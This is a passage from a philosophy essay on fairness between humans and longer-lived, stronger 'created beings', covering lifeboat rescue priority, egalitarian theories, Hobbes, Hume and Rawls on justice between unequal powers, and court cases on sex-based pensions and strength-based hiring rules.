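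A coin toss avoids this, but it ignores differences that almost everyone thinks matter. If the human had only a day to live, tossing a coin would seem perverse. The crew could instead hold a lottery weighted by the years each has left, which would give the human a one in seven chance and the created being a six in seven chance. That is a compromise between equal chances and saving the most years, but it still ignores how long each has already lived.

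### Which innings is fair?

Measuring how much life someone has had as a share of the normal lifespan for their group has some appeal. It favours neither group in the long run, and it fits the thought that a created being of 100 is still early in her adult life.

Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, considers the elves of fantasy stories, who have roughly human minds but live for centuries. If we were elves and the poor among us died at 80, we would think they had been denied a good enough life, much as we now think about human children who die. Yet we don't think this about humans who die at 80. Crummett is criticising Kagan's view that mental capacities determine what counts as a good enough life. On that view, the same standard must apply to humans and elves, so at most one of these judgements can be right.

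His explanation is that people base their idea of a decent life on how long their own kind can expect to live. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans lived about as long as a human mind deserves. This is a good reason to distrust any fixed entitlement, such as 70 years. But we can compare how long two people have lived without knowing how many years would be enough.

The share measure, which gives priority to whoever has lived the smaller share of their lifespan, has worse problems. Under this rule, we would save a created being of 49, who has lived 12.25 per cent of his lifespan, before a human child of 10, who has lived 12.5 per cent of hers. Few people would accept that result.

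Measuring people against the normal lifespan of their own group also gives bad results among humans. Tsuchiya and Williams (2005), in *A "fair innings" between the sexes*, ask whether men are being treated unfairly. In many statistics, women in the worst-off social class live at least as long on average as men in the best-off class. Women tend to have more ill health, but not enough to cancel their advantage. This can look unfair to men only if we measure both sexes against the same span. If the span were 80 years for men and 84 for women, a man of 60 would have had 75 per cent of his and a woman of 60 about 71 per cent of hers, so she would get priority, although women already live longer. Separate spans for each social class would be worse still, because a poor man who died early would count as having had a full span for a poor man.

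A defender could reply that better medicine or fairer working conditions might narrow these gaps, while nothing could make a human live to 400. But the rule would still treat someone's poor prospects as a reason to expect less for him, and it isn't clear why this becomes fair when no one can change them.

*Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999) argues that length of life alone is not enough to judge who has had a fair innings. Health economists often adjust for poor health by counting a year of it as part of a year. This would widen the gap between humans and created beings, because created beings stay healthy to the end. If a human lived to 80 and spent his last ten years in half health, his life would count as 75 healthy years, compared with a created being's 400.

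Years lived therefore seem the better measure of who has had less. The human of 30 has had less life than the created being of 100, whatever species they belong to. But years lived can't be the only consideration, because any created being over 80 would then be passed over for every human in every emergency for the remaining 320 years of her life. The crew should give some weight to what each person has had and some to what each would lose. In this case the human has had 70 years less and the created being would lose 250 years more, and reasonable people could decide either way. Of the four rules, only the share rule has to treat the created being's kind as important in itself, since the others require at most each person's age and life expectancy.

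### Equal shares over a whole life

Similar questions arise about money, housing and medical care. Suppose each year of good life counts as one unit of well-being, so a full human life comes to 80 units and a created being's to 400. Someone who thinks people should do equally well over their whole lives then has a reason to favour humans. It is hard to say where this should stop, because a human life would reach 400 units only if every year of it were five times as good.

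Peter Vallentyne's "Of Mice and Men" raises the same problem about animals. If animals have equal status, humans would have to transfer vast resources to them, which Vallentyne calls the Problematic Conclusion. Kagan's later objection to equal status for animals rests on this problem, and he avoids it by ranking animals lower. Humans can't use that solution here because the created beings are their equals.

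A difference in kind isn't enough to rule out claims of equality between humans and created beings. McMahan describes an ideal on which equally deserving people should gain equally from life overall, and he says a much longer life can make the outcome unfair. He limits the ideal to beings with roughly comparable capacities for well-being, which excludes dogs. On his account these capacities depend on the mind, so the ideal covers both humans and created beings. A human therefore has a stronger claim that a created being's 400-year life is unfair than a dog has about a human's 80-year life.

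Even so, most people would probably not want society to favour humans heavily. Crummett observes that fantasy audiences are supposed to react to discrimination between humans and elves much as they would to real racism. He also imagines an elven philosopher who argues that if humans were the elves' equals, elves would have to put human interests far ahead of their own. The philosopher thinks elves obviously don't have to do this, and concludes that humans have a lower status. Crummett thinks this conclusion is wrong, but he finds it no more plausible that elves must favour humans heavily. People don't favour shorter-lived animals over longer-lived ones with similar minds either. Greenland sharks live for centuries and mice for a year or two, but nobody gives mice expensive food to make up for their shorter lives.

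He thinks this is because people care less about inequalities when nature causes them. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it, while people with good genes who outlive people with bad ones just seem lucky. Luck egalitarians, who want to remove the effects of undeserved luck, think this attitude is a mistake, but social egalitarians, who care mainly about oppression and hierarchy, think it is right. Elizabeth Anderson, a social egalitarian, recalls Rawls's reaction to the film *Amadeus*, in which the composer Salieri resents Mozart's greater talent. Rawls was appalled that the film sympathised with Salieri, because he thought it envious to treat someone else's natural gifts as an injury to oneself.

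Humans chose to give the created beings long lives, so the gap in lifespan is not natural. But that choice took no years from anyone, so the gap looks more like one caused by good genes than one caused by racism. This would change if the makers could have given human embryos the same lifespan and withheld it without good reason. It would also change if the created beings used their extra centuries to gain enough wealth to dominate humans, a danger Crummett mentions in the case of elves.

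### Is 80 years a misfortune?

One could also resist the human's complaint by denying that a human who dies at 80 is badly off. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, distinguishes a being's level of well-being from its "fortune", or how well its life is going by some appropriate standard. A dog may have much less well-being than a human and still be flourishing as a dog. Many people base the standard on the being's species, which makes 80 years a full life for a human but a very short one for a created being.

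McMahan rejects using species norms to judge whether a life is unfortunate. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees with the minds of ten-year-old children, who breed with ordinary chimpanzees until the clever ones are the majority. This raises the norm for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees now count as unfortunate, although their lives are no worse than before. The created beings would raise the same problem. If they grew from edited embryos, they might count as human, and once they were the majority, an ordinary human life of 80 years would count as a misfortune. It would still count as a full life if engineers had built the beings from scratch.

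McMahan tentatively prefers to judge each being by its own mental capacities and potential. This gives humans and created beings the same standard, because their minds match. But he admits that comparisons with others sometimes matter. Nobody thinks he is unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls, because no human can, but he might if many other people learned to. Humans with created beings for neighbours might feel this way about living only 80 years, though humans who knew them only as the inhabitants of a distant planet probably wouldn't. McMahan thinks such feelings depend too much on whom people happen to identify with to support claims of justice. In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, Grau argues that since McMahan allows comparisons at all, he should accept comparisons within a species. Even if Grau is right, such comparisons would show only whether someone had done well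 for a human, and a man with a long life for a human could still have had 320 years less than his created neighbour.

### Levelling down and priority

Killing every created being at 80 would equalize the two groups' lifespans without extending any human's life. McMahan notes that if inequality is bad in itself, reducing it is good even when it benefits no one. Egalitarians can reply that the killings would still be monstrous overall, but critics who raise this levelling-down objection deny that they would be an improvement in any respect.

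Derek Parfit described an alternative, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. It gives no reason to kill the created beings at 80, because that would benefit nobody. But it gives extra weight to helping humans if we judge how well off people are by their whole lives.

Whom to rescue depends on how much extra weight the worse off should get. One simple version values every doubling of a person's total years of life equally. Saving the human takes him from 30 years to 80, about 1.4 doublings, while saving the created being takes her from 100 to 400, which is two, so on this version she should be saved. This version always agrees with the share rule when each person, if saved, would live out a normal span, but it relies on individual gains and losses rather than a norm for each kind. A version that gave much more priority to the worse off would favor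 saving the human.

Lifetime priority is less convincing for small benefits. On the doubling version, an extra unit of well-being counts five times as much in a life of 80 units as in one of 400. A human's headache would then matter five times as much as an equally painful headache in a created being. It seems more sensible to compare whole lives when deciding who lives and dies, and to treat pain according to how much it hurts now.

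### Super-beneficiaries

The created beings might instead have the stronger claim because they would benefit more from what they received. Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) find the term potentially offensive and distinguish super-beneficiaries, who are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from super-patients, who have superhuman moral status. Someone could therefore gain more from the same resources without having a higher moral status.

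Shulman and Bostrom write about conscious computer programs, which might become "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that gain far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. These programs might cost very little to run, think thousands of times faster than humans, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom see a powerful argument for favouring digital minds when energy is scarce, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten of them for a year. A simple utilitarian would have to give the digital minds everything, even if humanity died out. For a very rich future, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of all resources and are still far wealthier than they are today.

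A long life alone does not make someone more efficient at turning money into well-being. A created being lives five times as long as a human, but she also needs food and housing for all those years. If each year costs the same and is equally good, she gets no more well-being from each pound than a human does. If her muscles need extra food, she gets slightly less.

A created being does gain more from goods that people need only once. Twenty years of upbringing prepare a human for 60 years of adult life and a created being for 380. A childhood vaccine that protects for life does about five times as much for her, and a place in the lifeboat may do even more. For goods like these she is a modest super-beneficiary, though she gains far less than the digital minds Shulman and Bostrom describe.

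But many goods that look permanent wear out. Suppose the human of 30 and the created being of 100 both need a new heart, and a donated heart lasts 15 years. A transplant would give each of them 15 years, and the created being would need 20 donated hearts to reach 400.

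## Does justice depend on the two groups being roughly equal in strength?

Rules for sharing hearts and lifeboats are worth little to humans if the created beings have no duty to follow them. According to one tradition in political philosophy, people owe one another justice only while they are roughly equal in power. Humans would be the weaker party here, so the created beings might have no such duty. They could then agree that humans have the same moral status as they do, and treat them kindly, but still deny that humans have any rights against them.

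### From Hobbes to Rawls

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes grants that some people are plainly stronger than others, but observes that the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces. In *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, he defines equals as people who can do equal things to each other, and says that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do. Two people who can kill each other are therefore equals, even if one can lift three times as much as the other. This makes equality of power a range property for Hobbes, much as moral personality is for Rawls.

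Hobbes argues that without government, anyone might attack, so everyone has a reason to strike first, and the result is a state of war in which nothing is unjust. People escape it by giving up some of their freedom on condition that others do the same, under a ruler strong enough to enforce the agreement. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he makes one exception for someone with irresistible power, who would need no agreement and would have a natural right to rule everyone else. He has God in mind, and he bases God's right to rule on this power, not on God's having made us. So on Hobbes's view, humans could not claim the created beings' obedience merely for having made them.

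David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argues that justice is a virtue only because it is useful, and that it is useful only in certain conditions. People would not need property if goods were unlimited or everyone were perfectly generous, and survivors of a shipwreck would not respect it. He then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thinks humans should treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever humans wanted.

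In *Laws and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart lists some simple facts about people that explain why every society has certain rules. One is "approximate equality", which means that nobody is powerful enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart thinks this fact, more than any other, makes a system of mutual forbearance and compromise necessary. He also stresses that such facts could change. If people grew shells that made them immune to attack, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would disappear.

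Rawls used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. They include moderate scarcity, conflicting aims, and powers similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest.

An argument for releasing the created beings from justice could run as follows:

1. Rules of justice are mutual restraints, under which each group gives up things it could take and the other does the same.
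2. A group has reason to accept these restraints only if the other group could otherwise harm it or withhold something it needs.
3. The rules bind only groups that have such a reason.
4. Humans could neither harm the created beings nor withhold anything they need.
5. So rules of justice do not bind the created beings in their dealings with humans.

None of these philosophers holds exactly this view. Hart is explaining why legal systems have the rules they do, not when the strong may rob others. Hume thinks justice has merit because it is useful to society, not to each person separately, and he excludes the weak creatures because he thinks beings so unequal can't form a society. But a created being who wanted to take a human's house could start from any of their ideas to justify it.

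### Is triple strength enough?

Hume's creatures are weaker than humans in mind as well as body, and the difference in mind probably matters more. A horse is far stronger than its rider, but humans saddle horses because humans can make plans, tools and alliances that horses can't. The created beings would have no such advantage over humans, because their minds would be human too.

Weapons make differences in strength matter even less. Someone who can lift only 40 kilograms can still fire a rifle or poison a drink, and being three times as strong does not make a created being three times as hard to shoot. She is also vulnerable while she sleeps, which at eight hours a night would be a third of her 400 years.

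Humans could also band together. In a tug-of-war, where strength adds up, three humans match one created being. In a modern battle, numbers may count for more. In a classic model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, an army's fighting strength is proportional to each soldier's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. Even if a created soldier were three times as effective as a human one, which is doubtful when both have rifles, a human army 1.73 times as large would be an even match.

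Hume discusses two groups with similar minds and unequal strength. He says that men, if they united, would be physically strong enough to keep women under a "severe tyranny", but that women are commonly able to break up this alliance and share in the rights of society. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks relations between the sexes led Hume to add equality of power to his conditions for justice. Hume credits women's success to their charm, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. Men also depend on women in many ways, and created beings would depend on humans for as long as humans grew much of the food and staffed most of the hospitals.

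The created beings' lifespan is a greater threat to equality than their strength. If equal numbers of humans and created beings were born each year, there would eventually be five created beings alive for every human, because they live five times as long. They would have 15 times the humans' combined strength, ignoring the weakness of children. Their savings would also have longer to grow. At 2 per cent a year above inflation, £1,000 becomes about £3,300 in 60 years and about £1.85 million in 380. Human families, companies and churches can also hold wealth for centuries, so the created beings might not end up owning everything. But if they were most of the voters, owned most of the land and ran the courts, they could dominate humans without using their physical strength.

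Triple strength alone would therefore not leave humans powerless, but they could become powerless for other reasons. They would then need a better defence than their ability to fight back.

### Justice towards the weak

The argument has an ugly consequence if power shifts over time. The first hundred created beings might be infants in a laboratory, while humans controlled every army and police force. On this argument, their makers could enslave them without injustice, at least if the makers had nothing to fear from them. If the created beings came to dominate three centuries later, they could do the same to humans. The makers might worry about what the infants will remember, since the infants will live for 400 years, but this is a weak reason for restraint for a maker of 60 who can expect to be dead in 20 years. Anyone who thinks slavery wrongs the slaves in both cases must deny that justice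 binds only those who have something to gain from it.

Hume says the strong should treat the weak kindly but do not owe them justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this protects the weak too little, because on Hume's account we can sympathise with anyone but act mainly for those close to us. Kindness also gives the weak no right to refuse what the strong want. If a created being wanted a human's house, she might be kind enough to let him keep it or find him another, but the decision would be hers. Zagorac mentions the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans could be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures if they met a species with advanced technology.

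Hume may not have meant to approve of excluding the weak. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the passage as part of an account of how the borders of justice widen. Hume writes that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves as far above American Indians as humans are above animals, and treated them without justice or even humanity. Limongi adds that, on Hume's theory of sympathy, any feeling creature living among us can make us feel its resentment to some degree. The created beings would certainly feel the resentment of humans living among them, because they would recognise human anger and grief at once. But they could share that resentment without having to fear it, and without respecting the humans' rights.

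Allen Buchanan, the sceptic about post-persons, gave the most direct reply in a 1990 paper. He contrasted justice as reciprocity, in which people have claims only if they can contribute to a cooperative scheme, with subject-centred justice, in which they have claims because of their own features, such as their needs. He pointed out that whether people can contribute depends on how the scheme works. Suppose the created beings build factories in which every tool weighs 100 kilograms. Humans could contribute nothing there, but only because somebody chose those tools. It makes sense to ask whether that choice was fair to humans, but a theory that covers only existing contributors provides no answer.

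Martha Nussbaum extends this criticism to the whole social contract tradition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). In these theories, rough equals agree on rules for their mutual advantage, which leaves people with severe disabilities, poor nations and animals as afterthoughts. Nussbaum thinks the theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Baier makes a similar point about children, who have rights under laws they had no part in making. In Nussbaum's theory, dignity entitles people to a decent minimum of certain capabilities, including health and bodily safety. A human living among created beings would be entitled to these whether or not he could fight for them.

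Rawls can escape part of the criticism, because he bases the claim to justice on moral personality, not strength. We can read the circumstances of justice, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also apply to artificial persons, as explaining when people need rules, not who has a claim under them. A rule against queue-jumping is needed only where people queue, but it protects those too frail to push back. Rawls also asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they were human or created would hardly agree to let the stronger group take whatever it liked.

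Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves. He argued that people who can't avoid living side by side must put themselves under common laws, since otherwise each person's freedom depends on what others happen to want. This makes law more urgent where one side is stronger. On Kant's view, a human whose created neighbours could take his house at any moment would not be free, even if they were too kind to do it.

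A follower of Hobbes will ask why the created beings should care about treating weaker humans justly. One answer is that they have human minds, and many humans return lost wallets to strangers who could never have traced them. Some created beings would not care, just as some humans don't, but they would still have a duty to be just even if nobody could enforce it.

Hobbes himself gives a more self-interested answer. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, also from *Leviathan*, he argues that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so we should acknowledge everyone as our equal. *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade* interprets this rule as a way to play down real inequality for the sake of political stability. Humans, after running the world for so long, would surely think themselves the created beings' equals. Hobbes also warns that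 nobody can survive without allies, and that people who break their agreements can't count on keeping allies. These are good reasons for the created beings to offer humans fair terms, but only while humans can still cause trouble by refusing unfair ones.

Reciprocity may still play a smaller part in justice. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* proposes that our duty to share fairly depends on reasonable assurance that those who are able to do their part will do it. If the created beings could pay taxes but refused, humans might not owe them an equal share of public hospitals. This condition would not justify excluding humans from the created beings' hospitals for being weak, because it applies only to those who are able to reciprocate.

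### The argument from danger

Even if the two groups owe each other justice, they might go to war. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) predict that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children and, if these succeeded, to a new human species or subspecies. They think its members would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might try to kill the new humans first. Because of this "predictable potential for genocide", they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

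They propose a treaty requiring countries to ban any pregnancy that uses intentionally modified embryos or reproductive cells. They appeal to a version of the precautionary principle that requires those who propose a risky activity to prove that it is more likely to help than harm. The treaty would cover beings grown from edited human embryos, but perhaps not those assembled from chemicals, since nobody would have modified an existing embryo.

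Many countries already have similar bans. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 whose laws or regulations require restraint, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that, unlike most binding human rights instruments, this European treaty is concerned with the human species as well as individuals and society.

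The prediction of genocide has rather thin support. Annas and colleagues take their scenario from the biologist Lee Silver, who speculated about a split between the "GenRich" and the "naturals", and from writers such as the novelist Nancy Kress. *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, an earlier article by Annas, describes how crusaders and others justified killing by labelling their enemies subhuman, and warns that a "better" human species could lead to genocide on an even worse scale. The historical evidence is a serious warning, but the victims belonged to the same species as their killers, so the killing did not require a biological difference. If the label contributed much to the killing, then teaching people to see the created beings as a distinct kind would add to the danger.

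The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the created beings would be too strong to owe humans justice. If humans could strike first with any hope of success, the two groups would be roughly equal in Hobbes's sense, and both would have a strong reason to make peace. If humans could do no damage, the created beings would not need to strike first to protect themselves. They might still enslave humans for profit, and that possibility is a reason to limit their power, but it is not evidence that they would want to enslave anyone.

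*Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris, 2016) warns that artificially intelligent persons might differ from humans so radically that the two could not live peacefully in the same territory. This is despite the fact that it seems natural to expect humans and other persons to have the same reasons to respect one another, whatever their biology. The title refers to the Jewish moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, who argues that Jews bleed when pricked and seek revenge when wronged, just as Christians do. A created being could truthfully say all of this, though an AI might not be able to. The part about revenge is close to Hume's test for who is owed justice.

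The created beings would be easier for humans to understand than such an AI, but they might be closer rivals. Hobbes thought that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and can't both have it. Like humans, the created beings would want farmland, houses and good jobs, and they might keep them for centuries. An AI that ran on solar power in a desert might not compete with humans for any of these.

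Danger justifies much more caution before the created beings exist than afterwards. If humans decide not to make them, no created being loses a life she already has, so a serious risk of war could justify a delay or even a ban. People who would have benefited from the research could still reasonably ask for stronger evidence than a novel provides. Once the created beings exist, a peaceful one has the same moral status as a peaceful man, and we don't lock up a peaceful man because other men of his size have been violent.

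Forcing the two groups to live apart would be less brutal than a first strike, but it would still take away the freedom of people who had done nothing wrong. It might also make war more likely. Hume thought justice spreads as societies deal with one another for mutual convenience, and two closed territories would have few such dealings. Created beings who wanted to found their own town should be free to do so on the same terms as anyone else.

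Hobbes's remedy for mutual fear was a common power over everyone, which here would mean shared laws and courts, and a police force with members from both groups. Governments could also limit how many created beings laboratories make each year. To match the created beings' combined strength in the long run, humans would need about 15 births for every new created being. Restricting laboratories is much easier to justify than restricting how many children the created beings may have, because the latter would interfere with their lives.

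### Does greater strength bring greater duties?

Suppose a man is trapped under a 100-kilogram beam. A human who can lift only 40 kilograms can't free him alone, and does nothing wrong by running for help. A created being who can lift 120 kilograms could free him in seconds, and it would be wrong for her to walk past. The same principle applies to both. In a 1972 essay, Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Under this principle, people who can do more have greater obligations.

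Duties of restraint grow in a similar way. A friendly slap on the back from someone three times as strong as a human might crack a rib. Everyone should take reasonable care not to injure others, but for a created being this means learning in childhood to hold back, the way a heavyweight boxer does when he plays with his nephews. She would also have less excuse for killing an unarmed human who attacked her, because she could usually stop him without killing him.

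The burden of rescuing people could become unfair. If once every ten years a created being faced an emergency that only she could deal with, she would have to carry out 38 rescues between the ages of 20 and 400. But the best person to do a job need not bear the whole burden. If ten people see a child drowning, the strongest swimmer should go in, but the others can help replace her ruined phone. Humans who rely on created beings to pull them out of collapsed buildings could likewise pay for their training and look after them if they are hurt.

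Unequal duties don't imply unequal status. A doctor on a plane has a duty to treat a passenger who collapses, while the accountant beside her may have none, but neither ranks above the other. Her duty comes from her ability to help. Similarly, a human operating a crane has as much reason to lift a beam as a created being does, and a created being with a broken arm may be excused. A law that conscripted created beings as rescuers because of their origin would be much harder to reconcile with equality, because it would treat them as equipment and apply even to those who were no stronger than a human.

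Extra duties can also tempt people to claim extra authority. Medieval lords were supposed to protect their serfs, and expected obedience in return. A created being who had spent centuries rescuing humans might come to feel that they owed her obedience too. They might well owe her thanks for the rescues, but not for leaving them unharmed, since they could demand that of anyone.

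## When may a rule sort people by strength or lifespan?

A law that conscripted created beings as rescuers because of their origin would be a proxy rule, which sorts people by group instead of by a trait that someone could measure in each individual. Employers, insurers and sports bodies have long applied such rules to men and women, who differ on average in strength and lifespan. Courts have struck down some of these rules and upheld others, and their reasons suggest how to judge a rule about created beings.

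### Pensions and insurance

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. It paid retired men and women the same monthly pension for the same salary and length of service. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more, so the department took 14.84 per cent more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. One woman contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a man in her position would have contributed $12,843.53.

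The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with them. The justices accepted that women as a group live longer than men. But many women die younger than the average man, and these women took home less pay throughout their careers without getting a longer pension in return. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that even a true generalisation about a group is not enough reason to disqualify a member it doesn't fit.

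The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Stevens replied that people who share insurance always subsidise one another. The healthy pay for the sick, and single workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. He cited a study in which 20-year-old American men could expect to live to 70.9 if married and 60.6 if divorced, yet the department did not charge husbands more. It also charged men and women equally for its death benefit, although that benefit is worth less to people who live longer. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a non-white one, yet Title VII would plainly forbid an employer to set pension contributions by race.

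Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, argued that an employer can find out whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can find out in advance when she will die. Where individual assessment is impossible, he said, using sound statistics is as close as anyone can come to treating people as individuals. Justice Blackmun added that life expectancy carries no stigma.

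Burger was right that the department had to rely on averages of some kind. But sex is only one of the things that affect how long people live, and it was the only one the department took into account. The Court also pointed out that a pension paid for life already pays more in total to people who live longer, which doesn't require anyone to predict when a person will die.

The Court refused to order refunds because it feared they might harm pension funds. It also said that an employer could give every worker an equal sum to spend on a pension in the open market, where insurers still used separate tables for men and women. Burger thought this exception made the decision inconsistent. In *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception by ruling that employers could not offer women smaller monthly pensions through insurers the employers had chosen. Justice O'Connor, who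 cast a deciding vote, read Title VII as forbidding employers to burden people for a trait that is statistically linked to their group "but empirically false in many individual cases".

The European Union reached a similar result in a different way. A 2004 directive required member states to stop insurers from setting premiums by sex, but allowed states to make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made one for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it. The EU's Council of Ministers argued that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations, so charging them different premiums is not unequal treatment. In its *Test-Achats* judgment (2011), the European Court of Justice ruled that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was equal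 premiums, and an exception with no end date defeated that purpose. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012.

Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, describes the ruling as a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion backed by actuarial evidence. But the judges' reasoning was narrow. They relied on the directive itself for the premise that men and women are comparable, and did not directly answer the Council's objection.

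Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the judges in *Test-Achats*, observed in her opinion that lifespans depend heavily on work, diet, drug use and exercise (Kokott 2010). Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" because it was easier to record than any of these, and she thought that neither convenience nor cost could excuse this. She also compared sex with race. Skin cancer risk may vary with skin colour, but it would be plainly wrong to set health insurance premiums by skin colour, however good the data.

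### Height, weight and strength

Dianne Rawlinson had a degree in correctional psychology when she applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state rejected her because she weighed less than the 120-pound minimum for guards, who also had to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. Neither requirement mentioned sex, but together they excluded 41 per cent of American women and less than 1 per cent of men.

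Alabama defended its height and weight minimums for prison guards as a way to ensure that guards were strong enough. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the state had produced no evidence connecting height and weight with the strength the job required. If strength was what mattered, the state could test applicants for it and hire those who passed, regardless of their size or sex.

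Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought Alabama had made the wrong argument. Tall, heavy guards may deter prisoners merely by looking strong, and a strength test can't measure that. He believed the state might have won if it had relied on appearance. That argument would be awkward for a prison that wanted to hire only created beings, because a created being built like a human would look no more intimidating than one until she used her strength.

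Rawlinson lost her challenge to another rule, which barred women from guard jobs that involved close contact with prisoners in Alabama's maximum-security prisons for men. Title VII lets employers hire only one sex where sex is a genuine qualification for the job. The Court called this exception extremely narrow but thought it applied to these prisons. They were violent and understaffed, and sex offenders, an estimated 20 per cent of the inmates, slept in dormitories among the others. The majority feared that prisoners would attack female guards because they were women, and that this would endanger everyone. Justice Marshall dissented. A federal court had already found conditions in the prisons so bad that they were unconstitutional, and he thought the majority was using those conditions to justify discrimination against women.

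Marshall's argument was stronger. If hostile prisoners can justify excluding a group, then the worse a prison is run, the more easily it can justify discrimination. A warden could keep created beings out of a prison full of humans who hated them, or keep humans out of a prison full of resentful created beings, and would have less reason to restore order in either.

The Court also quoted an earlier test for the exception, which requires an employer to have a factual basis for believing that "all or substantially all" women would be unable to do the job safely and efficiently. Employers have rarely been able to show this about women, but they could show it far more easily about humans applying for jobs designed for created beings.

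### Groups that hardly overlap

These cases suggest four things to ask about a rule that sorts people by group:

1. Does the trait matter for what the rule is meant to achieve?
2. Could someone measure the trait in each individual instead?
3. How many people would the rule misjudge, and how much would the mistake cost them?
4. Would a rule that ignored group membership work about as well?

Men and women overlap a great deal in lifespan. In another pension case, a federal court in Oregon found in 1975 that most men and women can be paired by age at death, leaving only 16 per cent of women who outlive their male counterparts. Men and women also overlap in strength, so a rule that sorts by sex misjudges large numbers of people. Humans and created beings overlap much less, so sorting them by kind might seem safe.

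Differences in strength would mostly not justify a rule that sorts people by kind. Suppose the average human can lift 40 kilograms and the average created being 120. Suppose also that strength follows a bell curve in each group, with about two thirds of humans between 30 and 50 kilograms and two thirds of created beings between 90 and 150. If you picked one of each at random, the human would be the stronger about once in 175 tries. If a warehouse job required lifting 80 kilograms, about 30 humans in a million could do it, or rather more if they trained. A firm that hired only created beings would therefore turn away very few capable humans, but about 9 per cent of its new workers would be unable to do the job. A five-minute lifting test would avoid both mistakes.

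The test would exclude nearly all humans, so under *Dothard* the firm would have to show that the job required the strength it tested for. Disability law in many countries also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, which here might mean buying a hoist. If an inexpensive hoist let humans do the work, excluding them would be hard to defend, even though the test measured each applicant accurately.

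Lifespan differs from strength because nobody can test it in advance and because the two groups' lifespans barely overlap. No human lives to 400, and on the rough estimates of accidental death used earlier, between 1 and 5 per cent of created beings would die by the age of 80. The generalisation that created beings outlive humans is therefore false in only a few cases, which makes O'Connor's objection much weaker here. Kokott's complaint about substitute criteria is also much weaker, because the makers built long life into created beings, so the category isn't a substitute for factors such as diet or smoking.

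The difference in cost is also much larger than in *Manhart*. If both groups retired at 65, a created being's 335-year pension would cost about 3.9 times as much to fund as a human's 15-year one, assuming interest of 2 per cent above inflation. Her contributions would therefore have to be about 290 per cent higher than a human's, whereas women's contributions in *Manhart* were about 15 per cent higher than men's. If equal numbers from each group paid the same contributions into one fund, humans would pay nearly two and a half times what their own pensions cost. The Supreme Court dismissed the worry that men would desert a fund with equal contributions, since few people leave a job because they could get one benefit slightly cheaper elsewhere, but humans might well leave over a difference this large.

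Even a clean separation between groups doesn't determine who should pay. Only women incur the costs of pregnancy, but the 2004 directive forbade insurers to pass those costs on to women alone. One defence is that everyone depends on somebody having children, so it is unfair for women to bear the cost alone. A pension lasting three centuries mainly benefits the person who draws it, so the case for making others share its cost is weaker.

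The created beings could also object that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Kokott quotes, forbids discrimination based on "genetic features" and "birth" as well as sex and race. An insurer that charged them more because of their genetic lifespan would be close to breaking that rule, even if its mortality tables were accurate.

The simplest solution is to ask what the pension is for. If it supports people who can no longer work, a healthy created being of 65 doesn't need one, and a doctor can confirm that she is healthy without considering how long she will live. A human of 65 with a bad heart would qualify, and so would a created being who had lost the use of her hands. A government could instead let everyone draw a pension for 15 years in total, but this would leave a frail human of 81 with nothing. Testing people's ability to work would be expensive and sometimes humiliating,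 which is one reason governments use a fixed age, but the expense would be easier to justify when a pension could last 335 years.

### Separate events in sport

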